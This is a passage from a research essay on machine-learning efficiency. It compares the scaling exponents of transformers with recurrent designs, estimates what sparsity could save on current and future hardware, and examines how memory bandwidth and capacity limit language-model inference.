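- methods that make long contexts practical, whose value he cannot quantify
- optimisations for particular hardware
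- better training data
- changes such as learning from human feedback and extended reasoning, which efficiency figures do not capture well

Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. He suggests that this 600-fold fall might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimisation and 8-fold from data. He chose these guesses to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

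Byrnes first guessed a three- to fivefold gain for the core learning algorithm, then raised it to tenfold after commenters on the post objected. One commenter said the field had produced more than 40 innovations, listed about 15 that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and credited the Muon optimiser alone with a gain of about twofold. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, cite a gain of 40% for Muon. An author of the ablation paper replied that it stops in 2023 because Epoch AI's estimate does. Separate gains do not multiply fully when combined, so a long list of innovations doesn't establish how large the total gain is.

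The hardware optimisations matter most for the question of co-adaptation. The same commenter collected published utilisation figures for large training runs, which were 30% for a system in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 38 to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. Over those years chips became much faster and developers connected far more of them. Both changes make high utilisation harder to reach, so engineers had to do a great deal of work to keep it from falling. This work appears in the statistics as growth in computation, if at all. A design outside the family would start without the benefit of it.

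### Comparisons with other architectures

The LSTM result is unusual, because most studies have found that architecture has little effect on the exponent. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness and colleagues compared models for translation, language, images and speech, and found that better architectures lowered the error without noticeably changing the exponent. Their study did not include the transformer. In image recognition, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) that convolutional networks, the older design, were about as accurate as vision transformers when given similar amounts of computation.

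Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) and found that the best one could change with scale, so a ranking from small models might not hold for large ones.

The most extensive recent test involves xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations for a single run. xLSTM had a lower error than a standard transformer at every computing budget they tried. As computing increased, error fell at nearly the same rate for both designs, with exponents of 0.046 to 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.047 to 0.050 for the transformer. (These are lower than Gundlach and colleagues' exponents partly because Beck and colleagues did not subtract the unavoidable error.) The transformer's exponent was slightly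 higher at all five data-to-parameter ratios tested on both designs, so if the difference is real, xLSTM's lead would slowly shrink as budgets grew.

A recurrent network can match or beat a transformer per operation, so recurrence itself was not the reason the old LSTM fell behind. xLSTM's advantage comes largely from needing less computation for long text. Attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, while xLSTM's grows in proportion to the length. Developers can therefore use a larger xLSTM for the same amount of computation.

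The test was not neutral, because the researchers were evaluating their own design and trained both models with a recipe derived from xLSTM's. They also compared their design with a plain transformer similar to Llama 2 (2023) rather than the best current one.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Olmo Hybrid*. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in an existing 7-billion-parameter transformer with Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent. The hybrid reached the same error on web text with 35% fewer training tokens and trained at least as fast as the original. They project from smaller models that a transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion.

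They report that the exponents of the transformer, the hybrid and a purely recurrent model are statistically indistinguishable, which is weaker than finding them equal. The error margins were so wide that the researchers fixed the exponents at a common value to compare the coefficients clearly. At 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the interval for the projected difference in error between the hybrid and the transformer includes zero.

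Architecture can change the exponent within the transformer family too. Chen and colleagues added layers to a transformer during training, and tuned each variant separately at every scale. The growing model needed 1.55 times less computation than a standard transformer at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup>, and they project 2.7 times less at 10<sup>25</sup>. They suspect that earlier studies missed such effects by not tuning each design for its scale. If so, some reports of equal exponents are unreliable. The effect is modest, however, because the projected advantage grows by only half over about four orders of magnitude, whereas the transformer's lead over the LSTM nearly doubled with each order of magnitude.

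### Why the slopes are so similar

If the data determine the exponent, a new architecture can improve the multiplier but not the exponent. The survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes this as an empirical pattern that theory only partly explains. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) provide some of the theory in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the context gets longer. They used only these two properties, with no adjustable parameters, to predict how error falls with the amount of data. The predictions matched experiments with two types of transformer on two collections of text.

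Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, attribute the exponents to the models instead. They argue that the softmax makes error fall as the inverse cube root of training time, whatever the details of the data. Together with similar rules for a network's width and depth, this implies that error above the floor falls as the inverse sixth root of computation. They place today's language models in a single "universality class", within which architecture and data change only the coefficients. They think better classes may exist, but they present the whole scheme as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

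If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, an architecture that uses its context badly might do worse than the text allows, as the LSTM perhaps did, but no architecture could do much better when data are the limit. If Liu and Gore are right, a design without the features that today's models share might have a steeper slope. Existing comparisons can't show which theory is right, because xLSTM, the hybrid and the transformer all have a softmax at the output.

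### The selection problem

Researchers could afford to train every design in these comparisons on GPUs. A scaling study requires dozens or hundreds of runs, and low utilisation makes every run more expensive. The runs in Beck and colleagues' study used 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in total. On H100s, that would take about 225,000 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation and 4.5 million at 2%. Few laboratories would spend 4.5 million GPU-hours on a design that nobody uses.

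The modern recurrent networks are in the sample because their inventors changed them to suit the hardware. Merrill and colleagues point out that these networks, unlike classical ones, can process a training text in parallel because their memory updates are linear. This change also affects what the networks can compute. The original xLSTM had two kinds of cell, one of which must process text in order, but Beck and colleagues tested a version built only from the other kind. The study is therefore good evidence about recurrent networks that suit GPUs, but almost no evidence about other recurrent networks.

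How much this matters depends on whether the features that make a design slow on a GPU also improve its scaling. If the two are unrelated, the designs in these studies are a fair sample, and their similar slopes suggest that most other designs would have similar slopes. If they are related, researchers have excluded the designs that could have scaled differently. There is no direct evidence for either view. The LSTM is the only strictly sequential design in the language comparisons here, and it did much worse than the transformer per operation, but a single design from before 2017 is weak evidence about other sequential designs.

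Selective publication can bias the record in the opposite direction. Inventors usually test their own architectures, and they have less reason to publish failures than successes. The reported gains for alternatives to the transformer are therefore probably too high on average, even for designs that run well on GPUs.

Designs that suit GPUs poorly can still be tested at small scale. At 2% utilisation, one H100 would need about 14 hours to perform 10<sup>18</sup> operations, roughly the largest run in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Testing them is much harder at the scales where a difference in slope would be clear. A run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations would take about 140,000 GPU-hours at 2% utilisation, compared with 7,000 for a transformer at 40%.

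## Sparsity: how much work could be skipped, and how much hardware can recover

Sparse networks are the best-studied designs that GPUs run badly. Many of their numbers are zero, and multiplying by zero adds nothing to a weighted sum, so a machine that skipped those multiplications would get the same answer with less work. Researchers have measured how many zeros a language model can have and still perform well, and how much time current chips save by skipping them. Together, these measurements give an estimate of how much more time new hardware could save.

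### Where the zeros are

Weight sparsity means that some of a network's weights are zero. Researchers usually create these zeros by pruning, which removes the least important weights during or after training, and the zeros are then in the same places for every input. Activation sparsity means that some of the numbers passed between layers are zero. These zeros usually come from ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and their places change with every token. In a feed-forward block, each of these numbers is the output of one neuron. If it is zero, the neuron contributes nothing for that token, so the chip could skip all the weights that lead out of it.

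Some models have high activation sparsity without being trained for it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, found that 93% of the feed-forward activations were zero in Nemotron-H, an NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters. Many recent models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, which give slightly better results but few exact zeros. Spiking networks, whose units compute only when they fire, take sparsity further than ReLU does and suit a different type of machine.

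The zeros can follow patterns of increasing regularity:

- unstructured sparsity, where zeros can lie anywhere
- n:m sparsity, where at most n of every m neighbouring numbers are nonzero, as in the 2:4 pattern
- block sparsity, where zeros fill whole rectangles of a table
- mixture of experts, where a small network called a router chooses which large blocks, called experts, run for each token

Regular patterns are easier for a chip to use, but they restrict which numbers can be zero, which reduces the model's quality.

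### Why scattered zeros defeat tiled multiplication

Suppose 90% of the weights in a table are zero, at random positions. To skip them, the chip must store a position with each of the remaining weights. With 16-bit weights and 8-bit positions, each remaining weight takes 24 bits. At 50% sparsity, the table would be only a quarter smaller, even though half the weights had been removed.

With scattered weights, the chip then has to read each weight's position and look up the matching activation. In a dense multiplication, an H100 instead copies whole tiles from memory in bulk. Scattering also removes most of the reuse that makes tiling efficient, because scattered weights need different activations.

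The matrix units sit idle during this because they multiply whole tiles. They could skip a tile of zeros, but such tiles are rare. Even at 99% sparsity, the chance that all 256 numbers in a 16 by 16 tile are zero is 0.99<sup>256</sup>, or about 8%.

A programmer can therefore either multiply every number, including the zeros, on the matrix units or multiply only the nonzero numbers on the chip's ordinary circuits, which are about 16 times slower. At peak rates, the ordinary circuits would be faster when fewer than 6% of the weights are nonzero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) found that the ordinary circuits were faster only below 1%. Lookups and lost data reuse probably account for most of the difference.

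Activation sparsity adds the problem that the positions of the zeros aren't known until the chip processes each token. Some tokens also activate over ten times as many neurons as the average, so software that reserves the same space for every token either wastes most of it or runs out.

### Skipping 99% of the activations

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) tried to solve these problems with better code. The team, from Sakana AI and NVIDIA, trained transformers with ReLU and added a small penalty on the size of the activations, which pushed more of them to zero. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an average token activated 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each feed-forward block without the penalty and fewer than 30 with it. At this sparsity of over 99%, the model's scores on seven benchmarks barely changed. Quality began to fall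 when less than 0.5% of the neurons were active.

A modern feed-forward block has three tables of equal size, called gate, up and down. Multiplying the input by the gate table and applying ReLU gives one number for each neuron, which is zero if the neuron is inactive. Multiplying the input by the up table gives a second number for each neuron. The chip multiplies the two numbers, and the down table turns the products into the block's output. Cetin and colleagues' code multiplies by the whole gate table on the matrix units, because the inactive neurons can't be identified beforehand. While each tile of results is still on the chip, the code packs the nonzero values together with their positions, which avoids another trip to memory. It then reads only the parts of the up and down tables that belong to active neurons.

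The gains on H100s grew with the size of the model:

| Parameters | Change in inference speed | Change in training speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +17.0% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | +18.1% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | +18.8% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | +20.5% | +21.9% |

The training figure for the largest model also reflects a larger batch on each chip, which fit because sparse activations take less memory. At inference, skipping 99% of the activations reduced the running time by 17%.

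This is partly because the zeros affect only some of the work. In large models, feed-forward blocks account for over 80% of the operations. If the chip still has to multiply by the whole gate table, the most that perfect hardware could achieve is

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/3) = 2.1 times

the original speed. If it could skip the whole feed-forward part, the limit would be 1/0.2, or 5 times. Getting close to 5 would require a cheap way of predicting which neurons will be active. Deja Vu, a system from 2023, uses small extra networks to do this, but a wrong prediction can harm the output.

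The feed-forward share is lower in small models. If it is two thirds in the 2-billion-parameter model, the maximum speedup with a dense gate table is 1.8 times, and Cetin and colleagues recovered almost two fifths of the time that perfect hardware would save. They used existing GPUs, so better software might also recover some of the rest.

### The 2:4 compromise

NVIDIA handles scattered zeros by restricting where they can be. Since the A100, its matrix units have supported the 2:4 pattern, in which at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. The chip stores the remaining two with a short code for their positions, and a selector uses the code to pick the two matching numbers from the other table. The selector needs little wiring because it chooses among only four neighbours. Every group is the same size, so bulk copying and tiling still work.

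In theory this doubles the speed of a multiplication, but *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured a speedup of 1.4 to 1.5 times. The study estimates that using 2:4 sparsity for every feed-forward multiplication would make a 405-billion-parameter model train about 1.2 times faster overall. That estimate implies a feed-forward share of about half, although the study also gives 80% as the upper end for large models. At half, the limits calculated above would fall from 2.1 and 5 times to 1.5 and 2 times.

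Madhyastha and colleagues also tested Venom, a pattern that allows more zeros. For each group of rows, the software keeps four columns out of every 16, 32 or 64, then applies the 2:4 pattern to those four. With 16 columns, one number in eight remains. Multiplications ran up to 7 times faster, but neighbouring tokens had to use the same columns. The researchers therefore sorted neurons into groups, used a router to assign each token to some of the groups, and rearranged the batch to put similar tokens next to each other. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can collect scattered rows as they multiply, so they don't need the rearranging.

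The restriction reduced quality. A 1-billion-parameter model trained only with sparse steps averaged 51% on six benchmarks, compared with 53% for the dense model. Switching to dense training for the second half removed the difference, and the researchers estimate the whole run would be 1.35 times faster. Their estimate of 1.39 times for a 7-billion-parameter model looks too high. Only 10,000 of its 48,000 steps were sparse, so if the dense baseline also took 48,000 steps, the speedup could not exceed 1.26 times even if the sparse steps took no time. With the 2.2-times speedup they report for each sparse step, it would be 1.13 times.

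### What a sparse model is worth

Removing 75% of a model's weights does not make it four times more efficient, because it also makes the model worse. The right comparison is with a smaller dense model of the same quality. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, made this comparison for unstructured weight sparsity. They trained 160 image and language transformers with different sizes, amounts of data and sparsity, and fitted

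error = (p(1 − S)<sup>q</sup> + r) × N<sup>−α</sup> + (k/D)<sup>β</sup> + c

where S is the sparsity, N the number of nonzero weights, D the amount of training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. For a fixed N, a higher S lowers the error because training can choose which connections to keep from a larger set. But the expression in brackets never falls below r, so the benefit levels off.

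A model with 50% sparsity performed as well as a dense model with 1.6 times as many nonzero weights. At 75% sparsity the factor was about 2.2, and at 87.5% it was 2.6. An ideal chip that skipped every zero would therefore run the 75% sparse model about 2.2 times faster than an equally good dense one.

The exponent α does not depend on sparsity, so the gain is a fixed multiplier. Most of the models were small, with no more than 85 million nonzero weights in the language experiments, but the law predicted the error of a much larger model fairly well. Frantar and colleagues think that better pruning could improve the coefficients significantly.

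They also tested regular patterns, which suit hardware better. The 2:4 pattern was worth 1.56 times, almost as much as unstructured sparsity at 50%. A pattern that keeps one number in four was worth only 1.62 times, compared with 2.16 times for unstructured sparsity at 75%. Regular patterns therefore keep most of the benefit at 50% sparsity but lose much of it at higher sparsity.

### The wiring argument

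Gao and colleagues at OpenAI argue that no chip could make unstructured weight sparsity as efficient as dense multiplication. They trained transformers with as few as one nonzero weight in a thousand because such models are easier to understand. In Appendix B, they discuss how efficiently these models run.

Gao and colleagues reason that a chip that moves weights in tiles would spend most of its bandwidth on zeros, so a sparse chip has to send each weight separately to the circuit that needs it. Because any weight might have to go to any circuit, the chip needs "extra space" for wires and switches, which a dense chip can fill with multipliers. In a TPU, for example, each multiplier passes numbers only to its neighbours. A sparse chip will always do fewer operations per square millimetre than a dense one, and the paper concludes that weight-sparse models of this kind cannot catch up with dense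 models.

They are probably right about the area, but a chip with fewer multipliers can still win if it skips enough work. Let g be the factor by which sparsity reduces the operations needed for a given quality, and let d be the sparse chip's rate per unit of area divided by the dense chip's. The sparse chip is faster for its size if

g × d > 1

By Frantar and colleagues' law, d must be above 63% for a model with 50% sparsity, 46% at 75% and 38% at 87.5%.

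*Sparse-on-Dense* (Yoon, Ryu and Kim, 2026) provides measurements that can test this. It compares a dense chip with several published sparse ones, all designed for the same manufacturing process, by their speed per unit of area on the same sparse networks. The most relevant sparse chip is ESE, a 2017 design for speech recognition, because it combines sparse weights with dense activations. When 10% of the weights were nonzero, ESE did 1.8 times as much useful work per unit of area as the dense chip. Only a tenth of the dense chip's multiplications were useful in this test, so ESE's d was about 18%. The dense chip became the better choice when more than about 20% of the weights were nonzero.

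Even the 87.5% sparse model requires more than twice this 18%. A smaller dense language model on a dense chip would therefore beat a sparse one on ESE. In SCNN, a sparse chip for image recognition, the network that distributes results and the queues that feed it take up 3.75 times as much area as the multipliers.

These results support Gao and colleagues' conclusion for the chips designed so far, but not for every possible chip. Yoon and colleagues were promoting their own design, and none of the sparse chips was meant for large language models. Pruning for a single narrow task can also remove far more weights. After pruning for one language test, BERT, a transformer from 2018, kept about 12% of its weights and lost about 3% in accuracy. It ran faster per unit of area on ESE than on the dense design, but used more energy.

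### Saving memory instead of arithmetic

Yoon and colleagues' design keeps weights compressed in memory and restores the zeros just before multiplying on an ordinary dense array. The chip moves fewer bytes but does the same amount of arithmetic. The extra circuit adds only about 2% to the array's area, and the chip uses less energy than a plain dense one when fewer than 70% of the weights are nonzero.

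Moving fewer bytes helps most when a GPU generates text for only a few users. For a single user, the chip does only about one operation per byte of weights. An H100's ordinary circuits can do about 18 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so they are fast enough without the matrix units. If the chip reads half as many bytes, it can generate text almost twice as fast.

Several programs already exploit this with a bitmap, which uses one bit per position to mark the nonzero weights. At 50% sparsity, a 16-bit weight takes 9 bits on average, compared with 12 when each nonzero weight is stored with an 8-bit position. In *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference*, Kim, Lee and Do (2026) combined a bitmap for pruned weights with skipping unimportant activations. On two small NVIDIA GPUs, their code was on average 1.9 and 2.1 times faster than NVIDIA's dense library. They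 also report that large language models tolerate only moderate pruning, typically 30 to 60%, while smaller networks can lose 70 to 90% of their weights with little harm.

The saving from skipping inactive neurons shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because each token activates different neurons. If every token activated a random 8% of them, as in Nemotron-H, a batch of 64 tokens would need over 99% of the weights. With 0.5% active, the same batch would need 27%. In practice, active neurons overlap more than this, but large batches still need extreme sparsity to skip much work. Training has the same problem on a larger scale, so Zhu and colleagues use the zeros in Nemotron-H only to store activations compactly. This reduces memory per token by about 30% and leaves the multiplications dense.

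### Why training is harder to speed up

Training requires three multiplications for each weight matrix. The forward pass multiplies activations by weights. The backward pass multiplies errors by weights to find the previous layer's errors, then multiplies activations by errors to find the weight gradients, which show how to change each weight. Zero weights save work in the first two multiplications, but the third does not use the weights, so it remains dense.

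Gao and colleagues update all the weights at each step, then keep the largest and set the rest to zero. A zero weight can come back if its gradient is large enough, so training requires the gradients of all the weights, not only the nonzero ones. The researchers also keep the optimiser state dense. Adam, the usual rule for adjusting weights, stores two running averages for every weight, and training got worse when they discarded most of these averages.

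If one of three equal multiplications stays dense, perfect sparse hardware can make training at most 3 times faster. Gao and colleagues also start with a dense network and remove weights gradually over the first half of training, which lowers the limit to about 2 times. They believe these problems are solvable, for instance by choosing less often which weights to keep. Some methods already bring back zero weights at random, so they don't need all the gradients. Activation sparsity does not have this limit, because when a neuron is inactive for a token, its weights get no gradient from that token. Cetin and colleagues' code skips computing those gradients too.

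Pruning during training has a further cost. Frantar and colleagues remove weights gradually between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, so the network is larger than its final size for most of the run. They give a formula for the training operations, assuming that hardware skips every zero as soon as it appears. Combining it with their law gives the saving relative to an equally good dense model:

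| Final sparsity | Saving at inference | Training operations, relative to a dense model with N weights | Saving in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 75% | 2.2-fold | 2.1-fold | none |
| 87.5% | 2.6-fold | 3.6-fold | none; costs 1.4 times as much |

*The Journey Matters* (2025) explains this pattern. It finds that a pruned model's quality depends on the average number of weights it had during training, and that the compute needed to train it depends on roughly the same average. With 80% final sparsity, the average was 40% of the original size. The final model, at 20% of the original size, was therefore half the size of an equally good dense one, but took about as much compute to train.

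In 2022 Cerebras, which promotes its processor partly for its ability to skip individual zeros, reported that a pruned language model matched a dense one about five times its size. Frantar and colleagues point out that the sparse model had over five times as much training data, and that their own law also predicts a win for the sparse model under those conditions. With a fifth of the weights and five times the data, the sparse model takes about as many operations to train as the dense one, even if the chip skips every zero. It would take less computation to run, but a small dense model would also have improved with the extra data.

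### When data runs out

Frantar and colleagues assumed an unlimited supply of new text, and suggested that sparsity might be more useful when developers have to repeat their data. Wu, Xiao and colleagues tested this in *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), with 500 training runs on up to 2.6 billion different tokens, repeated up to 16 times. They kept sparsity constant throughout training, while regularly removing the smallest weights and adding new ones at random positions.

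Sparse models benefited from repeated text for longer than dense ones. The constant that controls how slowly repetition loses its value rose from 4.4 for dense models to 6.9 at 50% sparsity. Wu and colleagues think this is because the changing connections spread the updates over more weights.

Across the amounts of data they considered, a sparse model could match the best dense model for the same data with 8 to 10 times fewer operations, at 60 to 75% sparsity. With 1.3 billion tokens, for example, the best dense model had 2.6 billion weights, and a sparse model reached the same error with 0.68 billion nonzero weights and about 8 times fewer operations.

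This is the best evidence that hardware able to skip individual weights could greatly reduce the computation needed for training, but there are reasons to discount it. The count assumes that the chip skips every zero. Today's chips don't, so at 60% sparsity they would do 2.5 times as many operations, which cuts an 8-fold saving to about 3-fold. That threefold saving is available now, and new hardware would add only the factor of about 2.5. The comparison also uses the lowest error that a dense model could reach with any amount of computation. Near that point, dense training needs much more computation for a tiny improvement, which exaggerates the advantage of any method that gets there sooner. The results for 13 and 130 billion tokens are extrapolations, and developers can also use stronger regularisation (methods that discourage memorising) to get more from repeated text.

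### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts gets much of the benefit of sparsity without the irregular memory access. The software groups the tokens routed to the same expert, and the chip multiplies each group by that expert's weights as ordinary dense tiles. The chip skips experts that receive no tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues used a constant twofold gain for this design, but other studies find that the gain grows with scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts a more than sevenfold gain at 10<sup>22</sup> operations for a model that activates 3.1% of its weights per token. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) found that the gain over dense models grew with model size and training budget, and Forethought takes from it a figure of a 20-fold gain at 10<sup>20</sup> operations. The paper also found that it was almost never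 best to make each expert as large as an ordinary feed-forward layer, which was the usual practice at the time.

These estimates don't agree, since the larger gain is at a hundredth of the computation. Both come from fitted laws, which are sensitive to the dense baseline and the range of the experiments. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) finds theoretical conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constants of the scaling law and not its exponents, so the gain would grow little with scale. A gain of several times at large scale seems likely, but it is unclear how fast it grows. Even the 7-fold figure is far below the 32-fold saving that activating 3.1% of the weights might suggest, because an idle weight contributes much less than an active one.

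Operation counts also leave out memory and communication. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds that, at every budget measured in operations, greater sparsity lowers the achievable error but raises the best total number of weights. Developers have to spread those weights over many chips and send tokens between the chips. The experts also need large batches. If each expert receives 3.1% of the tokens, a batch must contain about 9,500 tokens to give every expert the nearly 300 that keep an H100's matrix units busy. Training runs easily reach this number, but a service with few users may not. Large lookup memories, which read only a few entries of a huge table for each token, depend even more on memory.

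The success of mixture of experts weakens the case for a hidden advantage in sparsity. Researchers could rearrange the zeros to suit existing chips instead of waiting for a sparse chip. The gains from mixture of experts are probably larger than the 2.2- to 2.6-fold saving that Frantar and colleagues' law allows for scattered weights on an ideal machine.

### How much is left

Fine-grained sparsity can still be added to a mixture of experts, since each expert is a dense block. For inference on a large dense model, perfect hardware could reduce the work about 2.2-fold by skipping pruned weights and 2.1-fold by skipping inactive neurons. If the two gains multiplied fully, which separate improvements rarely do, the total would be nearly 5-fold, or about eight months of growth in effective compute. A perfect predictor of active neurons would raise the total to about 11-fold, or roughly a year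 of growth.

A real chip would deliver less. If its wiring halved the rate per unit of area, a 5-fold saving would become 2.5-fold, and at ESE's 18% the saving would disappear. The chip should also be compared with the best current software, which already recovers some of the saving on GPUs. A mixture of experts may gain less, because it already skips much of its feed-forward work. If the feed-forward share of the operations fell from 80% to 60%, the limit with a dense gate table would drop from 2.1 to 1.7 times.

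Lower precision is a competing way to get some of the same efficiency gains. *Compression Scaling Laws* (2025) describes pruning and low-precision numbers with one formula, in which each compressed weight counts as a fraction of an ordinary one. Dense matrix units handle shorter numbers without irregular access, so manufacturers can reduce the resources each weight uses without solving the wiring problem.

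*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic and describes the potential of sparsity as "largely untapped" in commercial systems. The paper attributes this to the rush to release accurate models, the difficulty of predicting gains, and a shortage of performance engineers. If this is right, much of the remaining gain would come from better code for CPUs and GPUs. Manufacturers are also adding support for sparsity one feature at a time, from 2:4 matrix units to hardware in Blackwell that gathers scattered rows, so the gains are more likely to arrive gradually than with a single new chip.

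## New memory technology, and which architectures it would favour

Skipping zeros saves arithmetic, but a chip that generates text for one user spends most of its time fetching weights. Better memory could therefore improve efficiency more than extra arithmetic circuits would. But better memory would change which architecture is best only if some other design gained more from it than the transformer did.

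### The energy cost of moving a number

A chip sends a bit by charging or discharging a wire, and a longer wire takes more energy. Main memory sits on separate chips, so fetching a number can take far more energy than multiplying it. Mark Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford, published the best-known figures in *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014). In the chips he described, multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a total took about 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Fetching a 16-bit number from main memory took roughly 200 to 400 times as much.

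The gap is smaller on today's accelerators, which keep their memory next to the processor. Ma and Patterson (2026) estimate in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that a stack of HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory, draws 40 watts to deliver 1.64 trillion bytes a second. That is 24 picojoules per byte, or 49 for a 16-bit number. An H100 running at 700 watts and its peak matrix rate uses 1.4 picojoules for a multiplication and an addition, counting all the energy the chip uses. Fetching a number therefore takes about 35 times as much energy as using it once. By the same estimates, ordinary DDR5 memory needs 235 picojoules per byte, which is within Horowitz's range, so most of the improvement came from moving memory closer.

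*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI systems now spend more energy moving data than computing with it. For main memory, this depends on how often the chip reuses each number it fetches. If it uses a one-byte weight for a single token, the fetch takes 24 picojoules and the arithmetic takes 1.4. If it does 300 operations with each byte, the fetch still takes 24 picojoules, but the arithmetic takes about 210. Fetching data from memory is therefore the main use of energy when a chip generates text for one user, but a small one in training.

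### How batch size changes the value of faster memory

The same ratio of operations to bytes determines speed. If a chip can fetch data and compute at the same time, each step takes at least

time = the larger of (bytes / bandwidth) and (operations / peak rate)

When an H100 runs a transformer with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, reading the parameters from memory takes 21 milliseconds per token, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second. The 140 billion operations per token take only 0.14 milliseconds at the 16-bit rate, or half that in 8-bit arithmetic.

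If the chip serves several users together, it reads the weights once for all of them but does the arithmetic for each. Memory with ten times the bandwidth then helps less and less:

| Users served together | Time to read weights | Time for arithmetic | Gain from memory ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 0.14 ms | 10-fold |
| 32 | 21 ms | 4.5 ms | 4.6-fold |
| 128 | 21 ms | 18 ms | 1.2-fold |
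| 256 | 21 ms | 36 ms | none |

The table leaves out the key-value cache, which holds the keys and values of a user's earlier tokens. Attention reads this cache again for every new token, and users can't share it. Long conversations can therefore leave even a busy server short of memory bandwidth.

Training already keeps the matrix units busy, so faster memory would speed up only the small operations between matrix multiplications. If those operations took a fifth of the training time, a tenfold increase in memory bandwidth would make training about 1.2 times faster.

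Faster memory gives the same speedup to every design that reads all its weights for each token, so it is not a hardware shift by itself. Memory speed is also rising steadily. At the 22 trillion bytes a second that NVIDIA reports for Rubin, reading the 70 billion bytes would take 3.2 milliseconds instead of 21.

### Capacity against speed

Memory technologies differ in how much they hold as well as how fast they are. Dividing capacity by bandwidth gives the time needed to read the whole memory once, which is the shortest possible time per token for a dense model that fills it. The figures for on-chip memory come from Golden and colleagues, and the others from Ma and Patterson:

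| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth per second | Time to read all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory, Groq chip | 0.23 GB | 80 TB | 0.003 ms |
| On-chip memory, Cerebras wafer | 44 GB | 21,000 TB | 0.002 ms |
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1.6 TB | 29 ms |
| High-bandwidth flash stack | 512 GB | 1.6 TB | 313 ms |
| DDR5 module | 64 GB | 0.05 TB | 1.3 s |
| Flash card | 4,096 GB | 0.004 TB | 17 minutes |

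Memories near the top suit small models that must respond quickly, while those near the bottom suit models that store a lot of data but read little of it for each token.

### Large on-chip memory

On-chip memory, or SRAM, is built from the same transistors as the arithmetic circuits. It is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon. Groq and Cerebras have sold chips that rely on it for years, so the technology is mature. Its main limit is capacity. A 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per weight would need over 300 Groq chips just to hold its weights. Golden and colleagues found that Groq's chips gave one of the best combinations of speed and energy use for generating text with such a model if communication between chips took no time, but not when they included communication time. Ma and Patterson report that Groq and Cerebras both later had to add external memory.

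Bandwidth is also a poor guide to real speed. The Cerebras wafer has over 6,000 times the bandwidth of an H100, but in the test with a small model it was only 4.4 times faster per token. Once memory is that fast, other delays take up most of the time.

IBM's NorthPole chip places memory among its arithmetic circuits. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) describes a test of the chip that Appuswamy and colleagues at IBM published in 2024. The IBM team put 16 NorthPole cards in one server, each with 192 million bytes of on-chip memory and a bandwidth of 13 trillion bytes a second. On this server they ran a 3-billion-parameter transformer derived from one of IBM's Granite models, with 4-bit weights and activations. They compared the server with four NVIDIA GPUs, including the H100, which used 4-bit weights but computed in 16 bits.

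IBM reported that NorthPole, despite its older manufacturing process, took less than a millisecond per token and produced about 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy as the GPU with the lowest latency. The model suited the server well because its weights occupied only 1.5 of the 3.1 billion bytes of on-chip memory, so the cards never had to fetch weights from external memory.

The 73-fold figure exaggerates the advantage for a busy service. A GPU responds fastest to each user when it serves only a few, but it also wastes the most energy then. NorthPole's 4-bit activations gave it a further advantage in arithmetic and cache size. Larger models are also a problem, because a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would fill more than 11 such servers. The result is still good evidence that on-chip memory can save a lot of energy, but the model that benefited was an ordinary transformer.

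### Stacked memory and high-bandwidth flash

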